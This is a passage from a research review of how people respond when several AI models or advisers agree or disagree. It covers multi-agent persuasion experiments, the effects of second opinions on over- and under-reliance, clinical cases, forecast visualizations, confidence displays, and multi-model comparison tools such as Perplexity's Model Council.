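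*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found further evidence of social pressure. In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents always agreed with each other and used the same set of arguments regardless of their number. When the agents opposed a participant's view, people with three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people with one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents didn't have a significantly larger effect than one.

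In written answers, 3% of people with one agent mentioned feeling pressure to agree, compared with 12% of those with three and 20% of those with five. But about a third of people found the opposing arguments convincing, with no clear trend as the number of agents grew. Song and colleagues suggest that people saw the agents as parts of one system, so hearing several agree seemed more like repetition than independent support.

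People may react differently when a question has a right answer, because agreement can then be evidence about what that answer is. The results also raise doubt that near-even splits explain why a fifth adviser doesn't help. Song and colleagues found that five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one, even though the agents never split, but they didn't measure accuracy. They suggest that people resisted five agents because so much opposition felt like a threat to their freedom to choose, though they didn't measure this directly.

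### Experiments that assign dissent

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, avoided the problem of easier questions by assigning dissent at random. (A different team ran the Nobel Prize experiment.) Each of 127 people discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question of value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before the first round and after every round.

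In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. In the third, one agent opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in round three, and the last joined in round four.

On factual claims, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions the most. By the last two rounds, it had changed them significantly more than a single opponent had, by about 0.7 standard deviations. With unanimous opposition, 46% of people switched sides at least once, compared with 26% with a single opponent, but this difference could be due to chance. On questions of value, the three groups didn't differ significantly.

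The larger change in opinion counts movement in either direction, both toward the agents and further from them. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, they found no reliable difference between the groups on factual claims. In a shorter account of the experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), they write that unanimous opposition raised confidence more than a single opponent did. But the full paper shows that the figures they cite also describe changes in either direction, and that the rise in confidence was not significantly larger under unanimous opposition.

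The lone dissenter also had a different role than in the decision-tree panels, where it sided with a participant whom the majority opposed. Here it opposed a participant whom the other two agents supported, so it is unsurprising that she changed her opinion less than someone who faced three opposing agents.

The group in which agents changed sides comes closer to a direct comparison. In round three, those participants had two agents against them and one ally. Their opinions had changed about one standard deviation less than those of people who faced three opponents. But the gap was almost as large after round four, when the last ally had also changed sides. The agents' earlier arguments may therefore have mattered more than whether the participant still had an ally.

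Lee and Lee assigned the agents' positions regardless of which side was right, and they didn't report how often people reached the right answer, so their experiment can't show whether dissent steers people away from wrong advice more than from right advice.

Agreement also seems to matter when people and AI agents talk in larger groups. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that the agents' influence depended partly on how closely aligned they were with each other at the start. People were less willing to adopt a view if they thought it came from an AI, but more willing if it was close to the group's norm.

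Lee and Lee report that participants in their experiment didn't always trust agreement among the agents. Some who faced a unanimous group suspected the agents were following a script, and one asked why none of them was "raising a counterpoint". When two agents supported a participant and one dissented, some people dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. These participants changed their minds when the dissenter gave reasons that were easier to verify.

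## Does a dissenting second opinion also turn people against correct advice?

In most experiments, a second opinion that contradicts an AI tends to make people follow the AI's wrong advice less often but also reject its correct advice more often. A split panel has much the same effect. Whether people end up more accurate depends on how often the contradicted answer was right, and on whether they check that answer or just reject it.

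### What false alarms cost

Suppose one AI is right on 80% of yes/no questions and a second AI is right on 70%, with independent errors. On 100 questions, they disagree on 38:

- The first AI is right and the second is wrong on 24 (80 × 0.3).
- The first AI is wrong and the second is right on 14 (20 × 0.7).

The first AI is therefore right in 63% of the disagreements. A user who switches to the second AI's answer whenever the two disagree will give the second AI's answer to every question, so her accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If the AIs' errors were correlated, they would disagree less often, but her accuracy would still fall to 70%.

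Her reliance figures would look much better than that. If she used to follow the first AI on everything, she accepted all 20 of its wrong answers and now accepts only 6, so over-reliance falls by 70 percentage points. She now rejects 24 of its 80 right answers, so under-reliance rises by only 30 points. She still loses accuracy because the first AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

If she instead looked up the correct answer after every contradiction, her accuracy would rise to 94%. If she looked up only some of the contradicted answers and dropped the rest, her accuracy would improve only when she looked up more than about 42% of them.

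### Second opinions on every question

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments with online workers. They preregistered all three, publishing their planned analyses in advance. Participants saw an AI's verdict on each of 20 film reviews and decided whether the review was positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20, based on the reviewers' star ratings.

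The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while three other groups also saw another worker's opinion on every review. These opinions came from a pilot study in which 34 workers judged the reviews without seeing the AI's verdict. Lu and colleagues picked three workers who often agreed with the AI, three who agreed about half the time and three who seldom agreed.

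Participants didn't give a first answer of their own, so over-reliance here includes wrong answers that they would have given without the AI. These are the changes compared with the group that saw no second opinions, in standard deviations:

| How often the second opinion agreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 51% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
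| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Accuracy didn't change significantly in any group. In the first row, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the fall in over-reliance added 3.0 points to accuracy and the rise in under-reliance subtracted 4.6. If people always reacted this way, second opinions would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than 66% of the time.

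People spent significantly longer on each review when the second opinion agreed with the AI half the time or less. But they can't have been reading carefully. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, while reading 20 reviews of almost 300 words each takes over 20 minutes at a normal speed. Many participants probably used the second opinion as a shortcut rather than a reason to reread.

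Confidence changed in only one group. People whose second opinions seldom agreed with the AI were more confident in their correct decisions than people who saw no second opinions. Confidence in incorrect decisions did not differ significantly between any two groups.

Lu and colleagues also modeled how people responded to each individual opinion. For a typical participant and review, their estimates for the workers who often agreed with the AI convert to these percentages:

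| Second opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Contradicted the AI | 67% | 55% |

A second opinion that contradicted the AI made people follow the AI much less, and by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong. A second opinion that agreed did not make them follow it more. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a second opinion followed the AI less often than people who saw none, even if the second opinion made the same mistake.

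Lu and colleagues suggest that people use the general level of agreement as a rough measure of how accurate the AI is. If so, a contradiction on one review would also make people warier of the AI on the next.

### Does it matter who disagrees?

In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another worker and others that they came from a second AI model. All of the opinions came from the same pilot workers as before. The label made no significant difference. In *Do as AI say*, physicians also often failed to dismiss wrong advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

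All four groups with second opinions showed more under-reliance than the group without them, and three of the four showed less over-reliance. In the fourth group, participants believed that a second AI was checking the first and mostly agreeing with it, so they were the most like a user who compares two good chatbots. They rejected more right answers, their over-reliance did not fall significantly, and their accuracy dropped significantly.

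Accuracy also dropped in the group whose second opinions were labeled as human and came from workers who seldom agreed with the AI. Both drops may be partly due to chance, because the statistical tests treat 20 decisions by one person as if 20 different people had made them, which tends to overstate significance. Still, always showing a second opinion did not significantly improve accuracy in any group in either experiment.

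*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found the same trade-off with an AI playing devil's advocate. Using the AI this way reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether it performed well or badly.

### Dissent that carries no information

Many of the second opinions in these experiments were poor. Lu and colleagues report how often the pilot workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, which is enough to work out how much their dissent was worth:

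| Workers | Their own accuracy | AI right when they agreed with it | AI right when they contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often agreed | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Agreed half the time | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Seldom agreed | 42% | 78% | 74% |

The AI was right on 75% of the reviews overall, so a contradiction from a worker who seldom agreed with it was almost no evidence that it was wrong. People still followed the AI much less after seeing such a contradiction. Dissent was a useful warning only when it came from workers who often agreed with the AI, and even then the AI was right more often than not.

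A poor alternative can also fail to make people doubt wrong advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants who saw a second option beside the AI's recommendation followed wrong recommendations about as often as those who didn't. The paper's explanation is that the second option was even worse whenever the AI recommended a wrong choice.

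### Second opinions on request

A dissenting second opinion does harm when the AI is right, so Lu and colleagues tried letting people decide when they wanted one. In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could press a button on any review to see another worker's verdict. These verdicts came from workers who either often or seldom agreed with the AI.

Across all participants, under-reliance rose with the button, and neither over-reliance nor accuracy changed significantly. But most people never pressed it. In the group whose workers often agreed, 31 people (34%) pressed it at least once, as did 44 (39%) in the group whose workers seldom agreed.

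People who asked differed from people who didn't. They had less education and knew less about programming, on average, so comparing them with everyone in the group without a button could be misleading. Lu and colleagues handled this with propensity score matching:

1. A statistical model uses traits such as age, education and the score on a short reasoning test to estimate how likely someone is to belong to the group with the button.
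2. The researchers pair each person who asked with the person in the control group whose estimate is closest.
3. They compare how the two members of each pair relied on the AI.

When the AI was wrong, the 31 people who asked the often-agreeing workers gave its answer 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be chance. The 44 people who asked the seldom-agreeing workers also over-relied on the AI less than their matches, but they under-relied on it more and were no more accurate.

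Matching accounts only for traits that researchers measure. A person who presses the button may be more careful or more doubtful than her match, who never had the chance to press one. If people who asked the workers who often agreed with the AI showed no more under-reliance, the rise in their group must have come mostly from people who never saw a second opinion, and the results don't explain why. The rise might be a chance difference between the groups, or the button itself might have made people doubt the AI.

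Lu and colleagues conjecture that requesting second opinions works partly because people ask more often when the AI is wrong, but the difference was small. People who asked the often-agreeing workers at least once asked them on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. At these rates, 27% of their requests concerned a wrong answer, compared with 25% if they had asked at random. The quality of the second opinions probably contributed more to the better result.

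*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who could choose whether to check a chatbot's answer. When the chatbot was right, those who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, apparently because another source confirmed the answer. This doesn't show how people would react if a second AI wrongly disputed a correct answer, and the people who chose to consult more sources may have differed from the rest.

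### Conflict within one system

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in an experiment with a recent language model, GPT-5.1. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 made three judgments of each car, one from its photos, one from its specifications and one from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

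The table compares how often people followed the combined verdict when the separate verdicts were hidden and when they were visible:

| Photo and specification verdicts | Followed right advice (hidden → visible) | Followed wrong advice (hidden → visible) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 71% → 80% | 63% → 75% |
| Conflicted | 69% → 69% | 54% → 53% |

Seeing a conflict had almost no effect, while seeing agreement made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. In the film review experiments, by contrast, people followed the AI less when they saw contradictions, but agreement did not make them follow it more.

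How the conflicts appeared may explain the difference. Each verdict had only two possible values, so when the photo and specification verdicts conflicted, the combined verdict always matched one of them. Participants therefore saw a two-to-one majority instead of an even split. They may also have seen all three verdicts as parts of one system rather than as separate advisers.

Ignoring the conflict was the right response here, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. But people still treated agreement as a reason to follow the AI, even though it was just as uninformative. The experiment can't show whether they would have taken conflict into account if it had predicted errors.

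### Professionals who get conflicting advice

Researchers have rarely given professionals contradictory advice from two AIs. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, lists reactions to conflicting AI advisers as a subject for future research. The closest study is *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which gave some physicians several treatment options from an AI and others a single recommendation.

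Among the 158 physicians who left comments, seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Six expressed confusion or discomfort about divergent suggestions, and five of them had seen several options. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." These comments are few, but they suggest that physicians may think harder when they disagree with the AI than when the AI's suggestions conflict with each other.

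More often, the clinician holds one opinion and an AI supplies the other. Who is right when they disagree varies enormously:

- In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The AI was right in at least 76% of those cases.
- In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them (88%).
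- In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans, counting differences in the number, size and location of nodules. A specialist who reviewed the discrepancies sided with the report on all but two scans.

A clinician who always deferred to the AI when they disagreed would do well in the first setting and badly in the other two. The ear clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis 79% of the time when it differed from theirs, and 96% of the diagnoses they accepted were right. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time, so they would have done better to accept it more often.

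When a language model contradicts physicians, they have some ability to tell whether it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and those who were right resisted its wrong answer about 65% of the time. When they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support, but resisted wrong answers only 35% of the time, compared with 92%.

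A wrong second opinion can still mislead professionals who have already formed their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly replaced some of an AI's advice with plausible errors. When radiologists saw the false advice after their own reading, they wrongly changed their answer in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

Professionals may also misjudge how independent the second opinion is. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. As a result, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

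In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, a clinician and an AI diagnosed each case separately, and the system then pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians who used only conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, so the improvement could have come from access to a good AI rather than from seeing the disagreements.

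### When an alert should fire

If people react to an alert by dropping the first answer, the alert should fire only where that answer is more likely to be wrong than right. An AI's own confidence can help to identify those cases, as Lu and colleagues suggest. Suppose the first AI from the earlier example marks 30 of its 100 answers as unsure. It is right on 17 of those and on 63 of the other 70. If the second AI is right 70% of the time in both groups, the contradictions divide like this:

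| First AI's answers | Contradictions | First AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70 confident | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| 30 unsure | 14 | 9 (64%) |

If the alert fired only when the second AI contradicted an answer the first AI was unsure about, it would go off 14 times instead of 38. Dropping those answers would raise the user's accuracy from 80% to 84%. This works only if the second AI does well on the questions that are hard for the first. If it were right on just 55% of them, the first AI would be right in slightly more than half of these contradictions, and dropping its answer would no longer help.

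A warning may not stop people from following wrong advice, even when it appears on questions the AI often gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Participants who saw the AI's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

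Limiting alerts to unsure answers also misses confident errors, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that other models' disagreement helps most with those. In the example, a user would have to look up 24 confident answers to find 5 errors. That may be too much trouble for a trivia question but worthwhile for a medical one, if she has a reliable way to check.

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools read 3,902 scans for bleeding in the skull. Under a policy of sending specialists every scan that at least one reader or tool flagged, the specialists would have had to review 385 scans. Of these, 209 showed no bleeding and 176 did, including eight cases that both radiologists had missed.

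An alert could also depend on how much the user trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave arguments against its own recommendation when the user's trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low. Over-reliance fell from 56% to 42% at high trust, and under-reliance fell from 65% to 44% at low trust. The experiment had only 30 people per condition, and its counterarguments came from the same assistant, so it isn't clear that disagreement from a second AI would work as well.

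Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, because visible agreement made people follow wrong advice more often. They didn't test this design. Users who learned how it worked might take the absence of separate verdicts as a sign of agreement, and so follow the AI more often.

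## Is it better to show the spread among models or one uncertainty figure?

In most of the experiments so far, people read conflicting answers one at a time. Software can instead condense the outputs of many models into a chart or a number. A chart of every prediction can show that the models split into two groups, which an average would hide, but people tend to trust it less than a simple summary, and some misread it. A confidence figure is simpler, but it can warn people of an error only if it is low when the AI is wrong.

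### Four displays of the same ten predictions

Suppose ten models predict how high a river will rise tomorrow in a town whose flood wall is 3.5 meters high. In six of them, a storm passes out to sea, and they predict 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5 meters. In the other four, the storm hits the valley, and they predict 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 meters. Software could show residents any of these:

- **Every prediction:** ten marks on a scale, in two clusters, with nothing between 2.5 and 4.1 meters.
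- **A range:** 2.0 to 4.4 meters, perhaps with the average, 3.05 meters.
- **A vote count:** "6 of 10 models predict no flood."
- **One confidence figure:** "No flood (60% confidence)."

The average height is the worst summary here because none of the models predicts it, and it lies safely below the top of the wall.

The other summaries also lose information. Suppose the models had instead predicted 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.4 meters. The average, the range, the vote count and the confidence figure would all be the same. But if the town used sandbags to raise the wall to 3.9 meters, it would be safe in nine of these predictions and in only six of the original ten. Of the four displays, only the plot of every prediction would show residents this difference.

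The confidence figure can also hide whether the models disagree. Here the 60% comes from counting votes, but the software would show the same 60% confidence in "no flood" if all ten models had agreed that the chance of a flood was 40%.

A display can also combine some predictions and keep others apart. For the river, it could show two marks, one labeled "6 models, about 2.3 meters" and the other "4 models, about 4.3 meters". *Striking a Balance* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this partial aggregation because earlier research had mostly compared showing every prediction separately with combining them all.

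Intervals are the most common choice in practice. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) found 48 forecast displays that showed uncertainty. Of these, 29 used intervals, 14 compared several models or scenarios, and 5 described the uncertainty in words.

*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* describes 152 weekly reports to governments that mainly showed a shaded band for each day's cases. The band could obscure the height and timing of an epidemic's peak, and readers could mistake its edge for a predicted path. Drawing a few individual predictions over the band helped prevent this mistake, although the team lacked the capacity to formally test readers' understanding.

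### What people made of many forecasts

The most detailed experiments on this question are in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022). They used forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from a public collection of forecasts by more than 50 research groups. The forecasts came from epidemic models, not AI assistants, so the results apply to AI ensembles only by analogy.

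In the first experiment, 200 Americans each saw 16 charts. Fourteen showed between 2 and 15 separate forecasts. The other two summarized the ten forecasts with the best recent record, one as a single line and the other as a 95% interval, a band that should contain the true number 95% of the time. Participants rated how trustworthy each chart was from 0 to 100, then predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Deaths in fact fell by 32%.

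Padilla and colleagues scored "fall" as −1, "stay the same" as 0 and "rise" as +1, so a lower score is closer to the truth. This is how some of the charts compared with the 95% interval:

| Chart | Trust | Trend score |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | −0.12 |
| 4 forecasts | −25.3 | +0.05 |
| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | −0.68 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | −0.54 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | −0.49 |

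People trusted the 95% interval and the single line most, but these two summaries were among the charts that led to the worst predictions. Trust rose with the number of forecasts shown until about nine, then leveled off. In a second experiment with 299 people, the two summaries were again the worst for predicting the trend. Padilla and colleagues recommend showing roughly six to nine forecasts, though they expect the best number to vary with the data and the audience.

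The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks, because both experiments tested predictions of the same two weeks. In the second experiment, people predicted the trend better when the chart included the most optimistic forecast than when it included the most pessimistic one. This is unsurprising because deaths fell, and the pessimistic forecast would probably have helped more if they had risen. The large gap in results between charts with four forecasts and charts with five also suggests that the choice of forecasts matters as well as the number.

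The trend scores also leave out everyone who answered "unsure". In one group in the second experiment, 49 of 99 people were unsure after seeing two forecasts, compared with 6 after seeing the single line and 5 after seeing the interval. If disagreement is shown to warn people, making more of them unsure may be a success.

The charts were meant to show uncertainty through disagreement among the forecasts, but only about 21% of participants mentioned agreement or disagreement when they explained their trust ratings. About 39% mentioned the number of forecasts, and some of them trusted charts with more lines more, while others trusted them less. Another 17% relied on background knowledge, mostly by trusting forecasts that matched what they already believed.

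Some participants misunderstood why the forecasts differed. Thirty-five thought each line used data from a different state, although every forecast was labelled as covering the whole country. Participants also had trouble telling the lines apart. When 15 forecasts lay close together, only about a third could count them to within one.

Showing people several forecasts may also weaken the forecasts' influence. According to Padilla and colleagues, Leffrang and Müller asked people to estimate future hospital admissions before and after seeing a forecast. People who saw many possible paths moved their estimates toward the forecast less than those who saw a single line or an interval. Panels of AI advisers that disagreed had a similar effect.

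### Clusters, outliers and the worst case

Because a range shows only the extremes, it might encourage people to prepare for the worst. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) tested this with hypothetical temperature forecasts, not the output of AI assistants. Participants decided each night whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000, and a frost without blankets cost $5,000, so sending them was worthwhile if the chance of frost was at least 20%.

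One set of seven forecasts put the chance of frost at 30%, 24%, 17%, 10%, 7%, 6% and 3%, an average of 14%. Someone who treats every forecast as equally likely to be correct should go by the average and keep the blankets at home, while someone who wants to limit the damage if the highest forecast is correct should send them. Both policies are defensible, but a user who saw only the average couldn't follow the second one.

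In the first experiment, 156 people saw either all seven forecasts or only the outer bounds. The forecasts were evenly spread, and both groups gave more weight to the worst case than to the best. In the second, 142 people saw 20 forecasts, 19 close together and one far from the rest. They mostly followed the cluster, though they were still somewhat cautious. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people may discount a forecast that looks like an outlier.

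Whether users should discount an outlier depends on where the forecasts come from. If the other 19 models are independent and agree, the outlier is probably wrong. If they are near-copies of one model, they should count for little more than one forecast, and the outlier deserves much more weight. Showing only the range hides clusters that users would want to see, but it also keeps a large number of near-copies from swaying them.

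People who see all the predictions plotted may still fail to keep both clusters in mind. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each, using hypothetical events and five kinds of chart. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others picked one forecast and ignored the rest, and some relied on accidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed. A resident who averaged the river predictions by eye would get about 3 meters, the same misleading number the plot was meant to avoid.

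### Does a better confidence figure help?

A single confidence figure avoids these problems with reading charts, but it helps only if it is informative and people use it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer. Participants judged each image before and after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right on 12 of the 15.

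The AI's raw confidence averaged 88%, higher than its accuracy, so Cao and colleagues also calculated calibrated figures, which averaged 80%. They compared four displays. The last column covers cases in which the AI was wrong and the participant had started with the right answer:

| Display | Example | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | None | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 82 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
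| Calibrated percentage | 72 | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | In 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that any display reduced over-reliance. But the frequency format did help people adjust how much they relied on the AI. It was the only format in which they switched more often when the AI was more confident. It also lowered people's confidence by 2.5 points when they and the AI had made the same mistake, whereas confidence rose by 13 points among people who weren't shown the AI's confidence.

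The frequency format may have worked partly because it exaggerated differences in confidence. Its last number is roughly the AI's confidence multiplied by itself. Confidence of 70% would produce 49 and confidence of 90% would produce 81, so a gap of 20 points becomes a gap of 32. Participants didn't report understanding the frequency format better than the percentages. The study had only 50 people in four groups, so the result needs replication.

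Over-reliance may have persisted because the AI's confidence gave little warning of its errors. One image, which the AI misjudged with a raw confidence of 94%, accounted for half of the cases in the table's last column. People who relied on the AI most when it was most confident would have accepted that mistake. Cao and colleagues calibrated the AI across many images, which doesn't rule out confident errors on individual ones.

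A vote count such as "7 of 10 models agree" resembles a frequency such as "In 72 of 100 similar cases, this answer is right," but only the frequency describes how often the AI is right. The majority might be right much more or less than 70% of the time. Converting the vote count into a frequency would require checking how often the majority was right on past questions that split the models seven to three.

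### When confidence misleads

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people could gain from confidence labels that were always informative. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice marked as high, medium or low confidence. They believed the advice came from an AI, but the researchers had scripted it to be right on ten of the puzzles.

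On eight puzzles, the confidence label was calibrated, meaning it was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was miscalibrated, meaning the reverse, and on the other five it was medium. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was calibrated and by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

An AI that was always confident when right and unsure when wrong could identify all of its own errors, which is a much stricter standard than calibration usually implies. A perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to a best case than to what a user could expect from a well-calibrated model.

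Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two indexes of harmful reactions. In the table below, a number above 1 means that the harmful reaction was more common than the helpful one:

| Stated confidence | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, and low confidence led them to reject much correct advice. A warning that an ensemble is divided could also lead people to reject correct advice if they treat it as a reason to ignore the majority, as they often did with split panels.

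Language models offer another kind of confidence display, because software can highlight the words that a model was least sure about. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered before and after they saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good. The advice came in one of four forms:

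- **Plain:** an answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same advice with a reminder to verify it.
- **Highlighting:** the same advice with uncertain words in red (a probability below about 37%) or pink (below about 61%).
- **Implicit answer:** an argument or calculation from which the reader had to work out the answer.

The interventions could reduce over-reliance, but generally by making people rely on the model less even when it was right. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A person who follows 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad scores 2, and so does one who follows 40% and 20%, although the second misses much more good advice. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions.

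Of the three, highlighting affected reliance the least, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice. It marks places where the model gave no next word a high probability, so it can miss errors in high-probability text.

In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the model than after a right one. For example, someone might replace a right answer with the model's wrong one and feel surer than before. The disclaimer reduced this problem for people who followed the model, but again only on the logic questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 36% to 46% after the advice, but it would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

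None of these experiments compared the spread of several AI models with a single confidence figure on the same questions, so the comparison has to rely on the forecasting experiments and on what each display can show.

### What spread shows, and what it leaves out

A plot of every prediction shows whether the models cluster, how far apart the clusters are and whether any model predicts a disaster. This matters most when a decision depends on the extremes, as it does for the flood wall. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) suggests keeping forecasts separate when they rest on fundamentally different methods and readers need to see every possible outcome. It adds that researchers know less about how people perceive the underlying distribution from such displays.

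But neither the plot nor the range shows errors that all the models share. If every river model uses data from the same faulty rain gauge, their predictions could lie within a few centimeters of each other and still be a meter too low.

To see how misleading this can be, suppose that ten models each have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.5 meters. Part of each model's error is its own, and part is common to all ten. The spread reveals only the first part, while averaging the models reduces the first part and leaves the second untouched:

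| | Independent errors | Three quarters of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread around the models' average | 0.50 m | 0.25 m |
| Typical error of the average | 0.16 m | 0.44 m |

The second ensemble looks twice as precise, but its average has nearly three times the error. A user who trusted the narrower spread would choose the wrong ensemble, and judging two chatbots by how often they agree would mislead her in the same way.

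A confidence figure derived from the same spread would be equally misleading. A figure based on past results can be less misleading, because the record includes the errors that the models shared. If the river stayed below the wall 40 of the last 50 times the models split six to four against a flood, the town could show "40 of 50" next to the plot. Residents would then see the two clusters and how often such a majority had been right, though the record might not hold for an unusual storm. A person who asks several chatbots a new question usually has no such record.

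## Do tools that show several models' answers help non-experts?

Several companies offer tools that send one question to several models and compare the answers. The tools can save time, and people who try them tend to like them. But nobody seems to have tested whether they help non-experts avoid wrong answers, and some of the tools hide the contradictions that would have warned the user.

### Three ways to display a contradiction

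Suppose a user asks three models how to invest her £25,000 Isa allowance. Models A and B give investment tips. Model C gives similar tips but also corrects the allowance to £20,000.

The simplest tool shows the three answers side by side. This gives the user all the information, but she must read them all and notice that one sentence from C undermines the other two answers.

A tool can instead group matching passages from the answers and highlight the differences. This would draw her attention to C's correction. But A and B accepted the £25,000 figure for the allowance without stating it, so the software may find no sentence in their answers that conflicts with the correction. It might then mark the correction as an extra point from C rather than as a disagreement.

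A tool can also have another model summarize the answers, which leaves the user with the least to read. A good summary would begin with the disagreement about the allowance, but the summarizing model might list it among minor details, or leave it out because only one model mentioned the allowance.

Some products combine these designs. Entrepreneur's *A New Tool Flags Which AI Answers Need a Closer Look* (2026), a sponsored post, describes Clearafi, a web app that shows two or three models' answers next to a combined answer. The app marks each claim as agreed, partially supported or in disagreement, and gives a consensus score from 0% to 100%.

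A non-expert could easily mistake that score for the chance that the answer is right. In the earlier worked example with correlated errors, the two models gave the same answer to 594 questions. Those answers would all presumably get a consensus score of 100%, but 54 of them were wrong.

### Perplexity's Model Council

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched a feature called Model Council on 5 February 2026. The user picks three models and asks a question, which each model answers independently. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, a synthesizer then compiles a table of where the models agree, where they differ and what only one of them mentioned. The user can also open each model's full answer.

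At launch, only Max and Enterprise Max subscribers could use Model Council, and only on the web, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. Perplexity planned to extend it to the Pro plan.

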